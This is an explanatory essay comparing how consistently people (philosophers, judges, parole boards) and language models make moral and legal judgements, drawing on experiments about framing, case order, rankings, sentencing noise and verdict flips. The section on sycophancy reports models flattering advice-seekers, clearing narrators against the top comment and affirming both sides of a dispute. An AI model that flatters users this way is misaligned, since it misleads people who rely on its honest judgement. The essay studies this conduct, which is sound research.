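A sharper test is to ask people about a principle after they have all read the same cases. At the end of the 2012 experiment, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine is the standard justification for treating Switch and Push differently. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the order of a second pair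 of cases favored the same response, the figures were 70% and 28%. He concluded that many philosophers were choosing principles to fit verdicts already influenced by the order of the cases.

An effect of case order on the principles philosophers endorse would be the strongest evidence against the idea that experts judge by principle, but the 2015 experiment did not replicate the earlier finding. In it, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading Push or a similar case first. Too few of them took the version closest to the original to refute the earlier finding. The effect of order on principles therefore remains uncertain, though its effect on verdicts is well supported.

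Wording also affects people's choices. In the same 2015 experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 800 people. The safe programme would save 200 for certain, and the risky one had a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Some people read this version, and others read an equivalent one about deaths, in which 600 people would die under the safe programme and there was a 1/4 chance that nobody would die under the risky one. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

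The psychologist David Mandel has argued that this may not be a mistake, because people might read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have affected people's choices on the second problem as much as on the first. Instead, once people had seen both kinds of wording, their choices moved closer to an even split.

These problems are famous because they produce large effects, so they are a poor guide to how much wording usually matters. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 146 experiments that described moral options by their good or bad outcomes. The average effect was moderate, at half a standard deviation. Correcting for journals' preference for publishing striking results reduced it to 0.22 standard deviations. With an effect of that size,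 a random person from the group whose wording encouraged higher answers would give a higher answer than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect.

The philosopher Joshua May finds it reassuring that framing effects are small, and argues that they affect only a minority of moral judgements. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and reply that even effects as small as he thinks would be a problem. How serious a problem depends largely on whether we can tell which judgements the wording has changed. A careful judge could give borderline cases extra attention and trust the rest if only those were affected, but if we can't tell which judgements are affected, we have some reason to doubt them all.

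### Whether people's rankings fit together

The results so far make people look less consistent than they are, because a person can answer the same question differently at different times and still have a sensible ordering of wrongs. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter and colleagues repeatedly asked 28 people which of two wrongs was worse, using seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. To look for a sensible ordering, they tested whether each person's choices were transitive, meaning free of cycles like the one with the broken promise, the lie and the theft.

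People don't always give the same answer, so the test needs a rule for how much variation to allow. Under one rule described in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), a person has a single ranking and makes errors, but their answers must match the ranking at least half the time on every pair. A stricter version allows only a few errors, which the paper sets at no more than 10% on each pair.

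A different possibility is that the person has several rankings and uses whichever comes to mind. This still limits what they can say. Suppose a judge calls the broken promise worse than the lie on 80% of occasions, and the lie worse than the theft on 80%. The two judgements must come from the same ranking at least 60% of the time, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and any ranking that contains both also puts the promise above the theft. So the judge must call the promise worse than the theft at least 60% of the time. In general, where P(x, y) is the share of occasions on which someone judges x worse than y,

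P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1

All 28 people's choices were compatible with both a single ranking followed with errors and a mixture of rankings, and the mixture fitted best overall. The version that allowed few errors did badly. So people's moral choices had an order, but people didn't follow it closely.

This is better than it may sound, because few patterns of answers fit a ranking. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible patterns of which wrong in each pair usually comes out worse. Only 7!, or 5,040, of these amount to a ranking, so someone who leaned at random on each pair would produce one about once in 416 tries. They would pass a statistical test more often than that, though, because the test rejects a ranking only when the answers clearly contradict it, and answers close to 50% on many pairs are unlikely to do so.

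To estimate how often a person gives an answer, researchers also have to pool many answers, often about different examples of the same kind of wrong. Wasson and colleagues, who applied the test to language models, found that averaging across cases can create a tidy ranking that doesn't appear in any of the separate sets of answers. The same could happen with people.

Still, other research also suggests that people are fairly coherent. Regenwetter and Dana had earlier shown that data from many experiments designed to catch people making circular choices were consistent with transitive preferences. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022) reports an experiment in which people could resolve a dilemma by compromise, partly satisfying each of two conflicting values. Their judgements met a demanding test from economics, which requires that all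 of a person's choices can be explained as picking the best available option by one standard, even as the terms of the trade-off change. People do worse on repeat consistency and invariance than on coherence.

### Judges given the same files

The survey volunteers had no training in judging, and their answers didn't send anyone to prison. Professional judges might be more consistent. To test this, researchers have sent the same case files to many judges and compared the sentences they chose.

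In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked 50 federal judges in and around New York to sentence the same 20 defendants from written reports. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison.

A larger study in 1981 gave 208 federal judges 16 invented cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein reanalysed its results in their book *Noise* (2021). The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same defendant's sentence.

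Kahneman and his co-authors divided this variation in two. Some judges are harsher than others across the board, which they call level noise. Judges also differ over which defendants deserve harshness, so that one is tough on fraud and lenient with young thieves while a colleague is the reverse. They call this pattern noise. As with bias and noise in the formula for error, the squares add up:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

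In the 1981 study, level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, and system noise was 3.4 years. If every judge had been equally harsh on average, about half of the system noise, measured as variance, would have remained.

Pattern noise comes partly from a judge's lasting attitudes and partly from occasion noise, which is how much the same judge's sentence would vary if the same file came back another day. The 1981 judges saw each file once, so nobody can separate the two parts using their sentences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured something closer to occasion noise, but in volunteers answering dilemmas. Kahneman and his co-authors think occasion noise is usually not the largest part of the total noise, because people's judgments are closer to their own from last week than to a colleague's.

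If that is right, replacing many judges with one machine would improve consistency mostly because a single decision-maker would handle every case. A single human judge would also remove the differences between judges, but one person can't hear that many cases, while a machine could.

The files were limited evidence because the judges never saw the defendants or heard from lawyers, and they knew nobody would serve the sentences. Real hearings might have made their sentences more similar by giving them more information, or less similar by giving them more to react to.

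### What court records can add

Court records contain real decisions, but two judges hardly ever decide the same case. If one judge sends 60% of defendants to prison and another sends 40%, the first may be harsher or may have had more serious cases. Researchers can adjust for the offence and the defendant's criminal record, but not for what nobody wrote down, such as how sincere an apology sounded.

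Random assignment largely solves this problem. When a court assigns cases by lot, or nearly so, every judge should get about the same mix over time, so lasting differences between judges' averages must come from the judges. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) used this approach to compare American asylum adjudicators who worked in the same office and heard claims from people of the same nationality. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

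Chance differences in the cases each judge was assigned can't explain a gap that large. Suppose each judge had heard only 50 such cases, and every applicant had a 50% chance of success. The standard deviation of the difference between the two judges' grant rates would be about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 83 points would be more than eight standard deviations.

Average rates can also hide disagreement. If two judges each grant 40 of the same 100 claims, they may have picked the same 40 people, or entirely different people and so disagree about 80 claims. The gap between their grant rates is only the minimum amount they disagree. A grant rate doesn't show whether a judge is consistent, either. A judge who applied one strict standard every day and a judge who decided by drawing cards could both grant 25% of claims. Comparing rates also can't show which of the Miami judges was closer to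 being right.

Court records show that people become more consistent when they have to follow shared rules. In 1987 the United States introduced guidelines that tied federal judges to narrow ranges of sentences. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) just before the guidelines to 11% (3.9 months) in the years after. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and the economist and lawyer Crystal Yang later found that differences between judges had roughly doubled. A machine that applies rules should therefore be compared with people who have been given rules, as well as with people left to their own discretion. Critics also complained, as one would expect from McDowell's argument, that the guidelines made judges give similar sentences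 to people whose cases differed in ways the rules left out.

### The parole judges and their lunch

The best-known evidence that a single judge varies through the day is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. In each session, the share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start to almost zero by the end. It returned to about 65% after each break. The researchers suggested that judges get mentally tired and fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

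The inference depends on the cases being heard in no particular order, but Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order followed a pattern. People who worked in the system told them in interviews that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. About a third of prisoners had no lawyer, and they won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. Even a judge who never tired would therefore have granted fewer requests towards the end of each session.

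By itself, this would produce a fall from 35% to 15%, much less than the fall from 65% to nearly zero. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for lawyers and the grouping by prison. But Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, described another way the pattern could arise without the judge tiring. Favourable rulings took about 7 minutes, and refusals about 5. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, the cases at the end of the session will mostly be short, and short cases are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such sensible planning could account for much of the fall.

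The psychologist Daniël Lakens has argued that the effect is too big to be due to hunger. If missing a meal changed decisions this much, everyone would have noticed long ago, and no society would let surgeons or drivers work hungry.

The fall in favourable rulings was real, but nobody has shown that a given prisoner would have gone free if the judge had just eaten. Tiredness may still have some effect once the order of cases is accounted for, but it is probably much smaller than the original figures suggest. People often cite the study as a reason to bring AI into the courts, a use that the legal scholar Konstantin Chatziathanasiou warned against in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022).

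Better evidence supports a smaller effect of order. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted the previous one. The judges seem to have distrusted runs of similar decisions, although one applicant's claim has no bearing on the next. An applicant refused for that reason could fairly resent it, but for Colombians in Miami, which judge heard the case mattered far more than the order of cases.

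## Controlled experiments on how consistent language models are

Consistency is much easier to measure in language models than in people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had to wait a week before retesting people, who might otherwise have remembered their answers. A language model normally starts a new conversation with no record of the last one, so a researcher can give it the same dispute 15 times in a few minutes, then change one sentence and repeat the test.

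### The same question again

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models to judge Reddit disputes by choosing one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or the story leaves out too much to tell. The models' verdicts varied between runs on 4 to 13% of unaltered disputes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict on all three runs for 96.1% of disputes, and DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so for 86.6%. Among people, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint after a week, but they were judging harder dilemmas on a different scale.

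For 200 of the disputes, the researchers asked each model 15 times and summarised the spread of its verdicts with a number called normalised entropy:

NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if all five verdicts come up equally often. A model that blamed the other party in 12 runs and nobody in 3 would score 0.31. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04 and DeepSeek 0.16.

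Verdicts with a higher entropy score are more likely to flip when the story's text changes. The researchers estimated that altering the story would flip 15 to 25% of verdicts at an entropy of about 0.05, and 35 to 55% at 0.4. We often can't tell which of people's judgements the wording has changed, but we can ask a model several times and treat a divided result as a borderline case. This method is far from reliable, though, because some verdicts that a model repeats every time still flip when the story changes.

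### The same dispute, told differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten disputes show how little has to change. Part of one post reads roughly like this in the two versions:

| Original | Retelling |
|---|---|
| I went out with my ex for about seven months. I needed a chair, so he gave me his old gaming chair. When we split up, he said I could keep it. | The main person went out with their partner for about seven months. The partner gave them an old gaming chair and said they could keep it. |

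At least three of the four models changed their verdict. The retelling also turned an ex into a partner, which suggests that changing only the narrator is hard. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten disputes and found that all kept the core conflict, though 6% had some other fault, such as an awkward sentence.

A milder rewrite kept the narrator's own voice but removed the forum's jargon, replacing "AITA" (short for "am I the asshole") with "Am I at fault". These rewrites flipped 21.3% of verdicts, not far below the 27.3% for retellings in the third person. The flips are harder to excuse here because the narrator is still confessing, so a change of speaker can't explain them. But Van Nuenen and Sachdeva adapted their instructions to each format, which may account for some of the flips.

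Across all the changes to the text, verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other party was at fault. More than half of all flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all.

How researchers ask for a verdict can matter as much as how the narrator tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured methods on 1,200 texts. In the first, the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In the second, it explained first. In the third, it gave its verdict first but received its instructions in the system prompt, a separate message that developers use for standing instructions. The methods agreed with one another only 67.6% of the time, although none of them added a fact about the dispute. On unaltered texts, moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 11% of verdicts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.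 GPT-4.1 was the most affected, with 39% of its verdicts changing, even though it was also the model that repeated its verdicts most reliably.

People who tell a chatbot about a quarrel don't usually supply a list of verdicts. When the researchers gave the models only the story, the share of responses that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of responses gave no verdict. Another model sorted these free responses into categories. Two people who checked a sample agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time, but they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a response blamed the narrator at all, so the shift towards leniency is probably real.

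### Does thinking first help?

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 texts to four of these reasoning models, changing the method flipped 19.4% of verdicts, only a little less than for ordinary models. Schwitzgebel and Cushman likewise found that telling philosophers to reflect did little to make their verdicts steadier.

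Verdicts agreed across the three methods 37.9% of the time when the model's reasoning included a check of the conclusion under all three, and 76.2% of the time when it never included one. Different models tended to recheck on the same disputes, so hard cases may lead to both rechecking and disagreement. The rechecking itself probably didn't cause the disagreement.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five newer models with their thinking modes on and off, or as near to off as the developer allowed. Over 100 scenarios, switching modes changed 1% of verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from Gemini 3 Flash, 6% from GPT-5.5, 8% from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% from Qwen3.5. The models did very different amounts of thinking, with Claude using an average of 33 tokens per question and Qwen 2,639, so these figures don't show which model changes its verdicts least when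 it thinks more.

The study also tested rewording. Every model, in either mode, gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. Madur warns that ten pairs are too few to estimate a precise rate. A model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all paraphrases would still have about a one in four chance of changing it at most once in ten pairs, so these results can't rule out flip rates as high as those van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for a change of narrator.

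Another ten stories each came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as the person's race, religion or occupation. DeepSeek treated the three people differently in three of the ten stories when it answered without thinking first, and in one when it used thinking. For GPT-5.5, the number fell from two to one. Thinking didn't make any of the five models less even-handed, but a change of one or two stories is weak evidence that it helps.

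### A contradiction rate of 78%

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models four moral scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and her child says he is at the shop, although he died five years ago. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three questions meant to reflect the same school of ethics, then compared the three answers in pairs. They report contradiction rates from zero to 78%.

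The 78% is the average for the dementia scenario when the questions appealed to duties. With three models and three pairs each, that is seven of nine pairs. In two of the other scenarios, the same kind of question produced no contradictions.

Even those seven are doubtful, because the questions differed in more than wording, and an answer might reasonably change with them. One asked whether it was right to lie and stressed the duty to tell the truth, while another asked about telling the truth and stressed the duty to protect a vulnerable person.

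Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions by translating the answers into formal logic with the help of another language model. In their worked example, the right choice depended on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. They counted this as an inconsistency because the two conditions differ in meaning, but many people would accept both. The study is better evidence of how hard it is to define a contradiction between two paragraphs of moral advice than of how often models contradict themselves.

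### Yes-or-no questions

Researchers can avoid that difficulty by asking for a one-word answer, but one-word answers have their own problems. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 1.35 million questions about 20 dilemmas to ten models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed it. A model that answers yes to the first question should answer no to the second for the same action.

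Let p₊ be the chance that the model sides with the action when "yes" is the answer that does so, and p₋ the chance when "no" is. Then

leaning = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model is 90% likely to say yes when asked if it approves of pushing the man off the footbridge, and 70% likely to say yes when asked if it opposes doing so. It sides with pushing 90% of the time on the first question and 30% on the second. Its preference for pushing is 0.2 (0.9 − 0.7) and its tendency to say "yes" is 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3), so the tendency to say "yes" affects its answers more than the preference does.

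With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 on questions that listed "yes" before "no", where −1 would mean answering "no" to everything. Huang separated this pull into a preference for the word "no" (−0.70) and a preference for whichever option came last (−0.21). The model would have seemed strict to someone who asked only whether it approved, and permissive to someone who asked only whether it opposed.

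GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning off, looked almost free of this bias, at −0.08. But Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what. The model then leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether Huang asked if it approved or if it opposed. Every model showed some bias of this kind, and the newest were not the least biased. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting but several larger ones with thinking off.

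The models' underlying judgements were steadier. When Huang had them rate each action on scales, in 24 different forms, the ratings mostly agreed, with a spread of between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings also largely matched the decisions the models stated in their own words, as classified by a second model, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

This seems to conflict with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, in which free responses differed most from the rest, but the two experiments set different tasks. Huang's models read both courses of action and had to choose between them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models only a story, and a model that isn't asked to judge will often offer comfort or practical advice.

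### Whether the rankings fit together

Wasson and colleagues tested whether five models' moral choices were transitive (free of cycles), using the same seven kinds of wrong that Regenwetter and colleagues used with people.

First, the researchers paired one-sentence descriptions of the seven wrongs, which made 21 pairs at each of six levels of severity. They presented each pair in both orders, and the model had to say which situation was morally worse, answering only "1" or "2". They read the probability the model gave each number as its first token rather than sampling answers, so one question was enough to learn that a model would choose the lie, say, 70% of the time. Five models, six levels and two orders gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities.

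They then checked whether each set fitted a ranking:

| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single ranking, held weakly | At least 50% of choices on every pair follow one ranking | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Single ranking, held firmly | At least 90% of choices on every pair follow it | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Mixture of rankings | Choices could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 (22%) |

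The models passed the weak test far more often than they would have if their preferences on each pair had been random. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak test on 10 of its 12 sets and the firm test on 6. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the weak test on 9 sets and the firm test on none. All 28 people in the earlier study passed the weak test, but their version allowed for chance, whereas a model fails if a probability misses the threshold even slightly.

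More troublingly, reversing the order of the same two wrongs gave a different ranking or a different set of cycles in 26 of the 30 comparisons. This is a strict standard, because two neighbouring wrongs swapping places is enough to fail it. But some changes were large. In one set from xAI's Grok, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

Averaging hid almost all of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models passed the weak test. All four now ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, much as most people do. An invented example shows how averages can produce an order that was never there:

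| Chance of judging | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise worse than lie | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Lie worse than theft | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Promise worse than theft | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Result | A cycle | Lie, promise, theft | Promise, lie, theft |

The first set has no ranking, the second ranks the lie first, and the average ranks the promise first, which neither set does. The same thing happened with real models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averages but did not pass it on any of its 12 individual sets.

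Averaging over the two orders is reasonable, since it could cancel the effect of order and so reveal the model's underlying view, much as Huang's method does. But someone who asks a model for advice gets one answer, to one case, in one order. The shared ranking may also be partly due to the examples, since people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyalties at every level.

All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method reads a probability from the first token, and any reasoning would come before the answer. The test also left out Claude, because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning first would make the rankings firmer or only improve the models' arguments for the rankings they already have.

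### Taking both sides

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests that measure how much models flatter people who ask for personal advice. Earlier tests of sycophancy had mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France, but requests for advice seldom contain claims that are so easy to check.

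One of their measures used Reddit disputes in which the top commenter blamed the narrator. On average, eight models cleared the narrator in 42% of these disputes. In one, the narrator had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. The top commenter blamed him, but OpenAI's GPT-4o praised his intention to clean up. However, this measure treats the top commenter's judgment as correct, and a model that clears the narrator may simply disagree with it.

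Testing a model on both sides of a conflict largely avoids the problem. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the second version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with her colleagues. The model must answer "at fault" or "not at fault" each time, and it counts as sycophantic if it answers "not at fault" both times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that when Cheng's group gave models opposing accounts, the models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases.

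Some of those cases may not be flattery, because with only two answers to choose from, the only way to judge that nobody did wrong is to clear both people. A model that condemned everyone would also get a perfect score, although it would be no better at telling who was in the wrong.

Klem and Peters ran 1,000 such pairs on four models, using both the public apps and the interface that developers use to connect their own software. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 43% of pairs in the app and 82.3% through the developers' interface. But the apps were generally more flattering on the benchmark's other measures, such as softening deserved criticism. Companies often add instructions and other features to their apps, which may explain the differences. Klem and Peters cite a review that found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on the developers' interface, so published rates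 may not apply to the chatbots that most people use.

A few well-chosen examples in the prompt can reduce sycophancy. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that training a model for consistency left its sycophancy almost unchanged. When they showed the model without that training four well-chosen examples before each question, the share of disputes in which it took both sides fell from 45.3% to 26.8%. Arbitrary examples didn't help. But the well-chosen ones also made the model more willing to accept the narrator's framing of the story.

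A narrator who insists he did nothing wrong can also make models more likely to blame him. In another of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's disputes, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Across all disputes, such self-defence slightly increased blame. The models may have learned the human habit of distrusting people who protest their innocence. That habit is sometimes sensible, but the man's protest has no bearing on whether he was wrong to question her choice.

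### Good answers and good reasons

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues argue that researchers have tested models for moral performance and then drawn conclusions about moral competence, which requires giving good answers for the right reasons. Co-author Joshua May is the philosopher who thinks framing affects only a minority of human moral judgements. His university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), describes what Haas and colleagues propose.

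Their first concern is that a model may give a good answer from memory, since it has probably read the trolley problem and decades of commentary on it. They want new questions that are likely to draw a familiar but wrong answer, including one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own child's half-brother. They also want testers to put each case in several wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when it changed from multiple choice to a brief open response.

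Testers should then change the facts of a case one at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Most of the experiments above check only whether a model ignores irrelevant details like the day, so a model could do well on them even if it also ignored relevant ones like the party.

Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for such tests. Madur also had the models name the ethical theory behind each verdict. Switching thinking on changed the named theory in 9 to 19% of scenarios, and for every model it changed the theory more often than the verdict. If the stated theory changes while the verdict stays the same, the theory probably didn't produce the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly regard models' explanations as rationalisations of the verdict.

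People do this as well, and order affects even professional philosophers' judgments, so instability alone can't prove a judge lacks competence. It may be better to treat competence as a matter of degree and ask how much of the variation in a judge's answers comes from things that matter. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he allows that later ones might be. He and his co-authors also accept that no test will settle whose standards to use, since morality varies between cultures and fields of work.

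### Disagreement between models

Language models disagree with each other more than they disagree with themselves. Any two of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models gave the same verdict on about 71% of disputes, whereas each model gave the same verdict on all three runs at least 86% of the time. Human judges also seem to differ more from their colleagues than from themselves a week earlier.

With thinking off, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios. Agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, but Madur had selected those scenarios because the models disagreed about them. Five models make ten pairs, of which six agree if one model differs from the rest and four agree if the split is three to two. An average of 5.4 pairs agreed, so in most of the 21 scenarios only one model differed from the rest. With thinking on, the average rose to 6.7, but that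 increase is too small to be convincing given how many comparisons the study made.

Models also differ in which requests they will carry out. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady gave models from four companies 100 everyday tasks that each involve an ethical problem. In one, a doctor wants to bypass the rules to enrol a child in a cancer study. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 24% of the requests that would break a moral duty. Grok 4.2 carried out almost any request, with little comment on the ethics. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour more than the other models when its system prompt told it to care about duties or about outcomes, so two businesses using it could get different moral behaviour.

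Three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did the scoring by majority vote, and models from the same companies were among those being scored. Any moral assumptions the three share would have affected the results. Refusing a task is also different from judging it wrong, since a model might disapprove of a request and still carry it out.

Models also differ in which groups they favour. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) ran 50,400 trials on nine models, varying characteristics that discrimination law typically protects, such as race or sex. These characteristics affected every model's choices. Open models leaned more towards marginalised groups, while closed models tended to favour mainstream groups.

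Disagreement between models from different companies may reveal some errors that nine copies of one model would all make, so a court could review a case when the models disagree. If courts each relied on a single company's model, each would treat its own defendants more consistently, but someone accused of the same offence in the next state could still get a different verdict because the court there used another company's model.

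## The same cases put to models and to people

People reversed 14% of their ratings after a week, and language models' verdicts on unaltered Reddit disputes varied 4 to 13% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the people rated harder cases on a different scale.

The number of readings matters too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared two answers from each person, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three from each model. Suppose a judge condemns Ana on 95% of readings and excuses her on the other 5%:

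chance that two readings differ = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

chance that three readings are not all the same = 1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³ ≈ 14.3%

The same judge looks one and a half times as inconsistent on the second test. A fair comparison requires giving people and models the same cases and possible answers. Legal cases suit this well because the law sometimes settles which answer is right.

### A war-crimes appeal

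Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The appeal had four versions, which portrayed the defendant as sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways and included a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same point) that supported or opposed the lower court's decision. Law professors predicted that the precedent would affect the judges' decisions more than the defendant's portrayal.

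They were wrong. The judges upheld the decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other, and the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet in their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like.

The experiment had only about 16 judges for each defendant, so the standard error of the gap is as much as 18 points. The true effect of sympathy could be much smaller or larger than 45 points, and a moderate effect of precedent could have gone undetected.

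In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the result with judges. Law students in the same experiment had responded much as the model did. Legal scholars call this way of judging formalism, which means deciding by the stated rule alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences.

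Posner and Saran tried to make the model's decisions more like those of the judges. In some prompts they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in others they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

One possible explanation is the text models learn from. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner argued that AI learns the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to what actually moves judges. The war-crimes experiment suggests how much that story can leave out, since someone who read only those judges' reasons would never have guessed that the defendant's character mattered. A model that learns from written opinions may therefore be copying the judges' account of how they decide, and following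 it more faithfully than they do.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second comparison uses a drier question with a clearer answer. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a claim for compensation after a car accident. Suppose the crash happened in Kansas but both people involved live in Nebraska. A court in Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened, so it should apply Kansas law. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which in a case like this is usually the state where both people live, Nebraska.

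Lawyers call Wyoming's test a rule because it specifies which fact decides the case. South Dakota's test is a standard, under which the judge weighs several facts. The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard.

Posner and his collaborators later put this case to language models. The best of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied the law with complete consistency and made no mistakes. Some other models made errors, though the University of Chicago Law School's account of the lecture describes the models as making none.

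With only 30 judges, their 77% has a margin of error of about 15 points, but a model that is always right still does better. The judges were at some disadvantage, though, because in a real court they could send a technical question like this to a clerk and would know that a higher court might correct them. Klerman and Spamann conclude that the law has limited force when nobody enforces it through appeals or public scrutiny. A model's training data may also have included accounts of the experiment, since the original study came out first.

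The perfect score is harder to interpret under the standard than under the rule, because a standard is meant to give judges some discretion and the experiment counts every departure from the law as an error.

### Whether the judges' departures are a strength

GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did, but that doesn't make it a better judge. Posner and Saran point out that it judged like a group of students whom most people would not consider qualified, and they think the question of which is better may depend on issues that legal philosophers have argued about for centuries. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of their paper that the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited, goes further and describes departures from strict formalism as essential to judging, because experienced judges know when following precedent would be unjust.

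The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because the differences between experienced judges and students aren't necessarily all improvements. Judges are surely better at many things, such as running a trial or spotting a dishonest witness, but years on the bench might also make them more confident in their sympathies.

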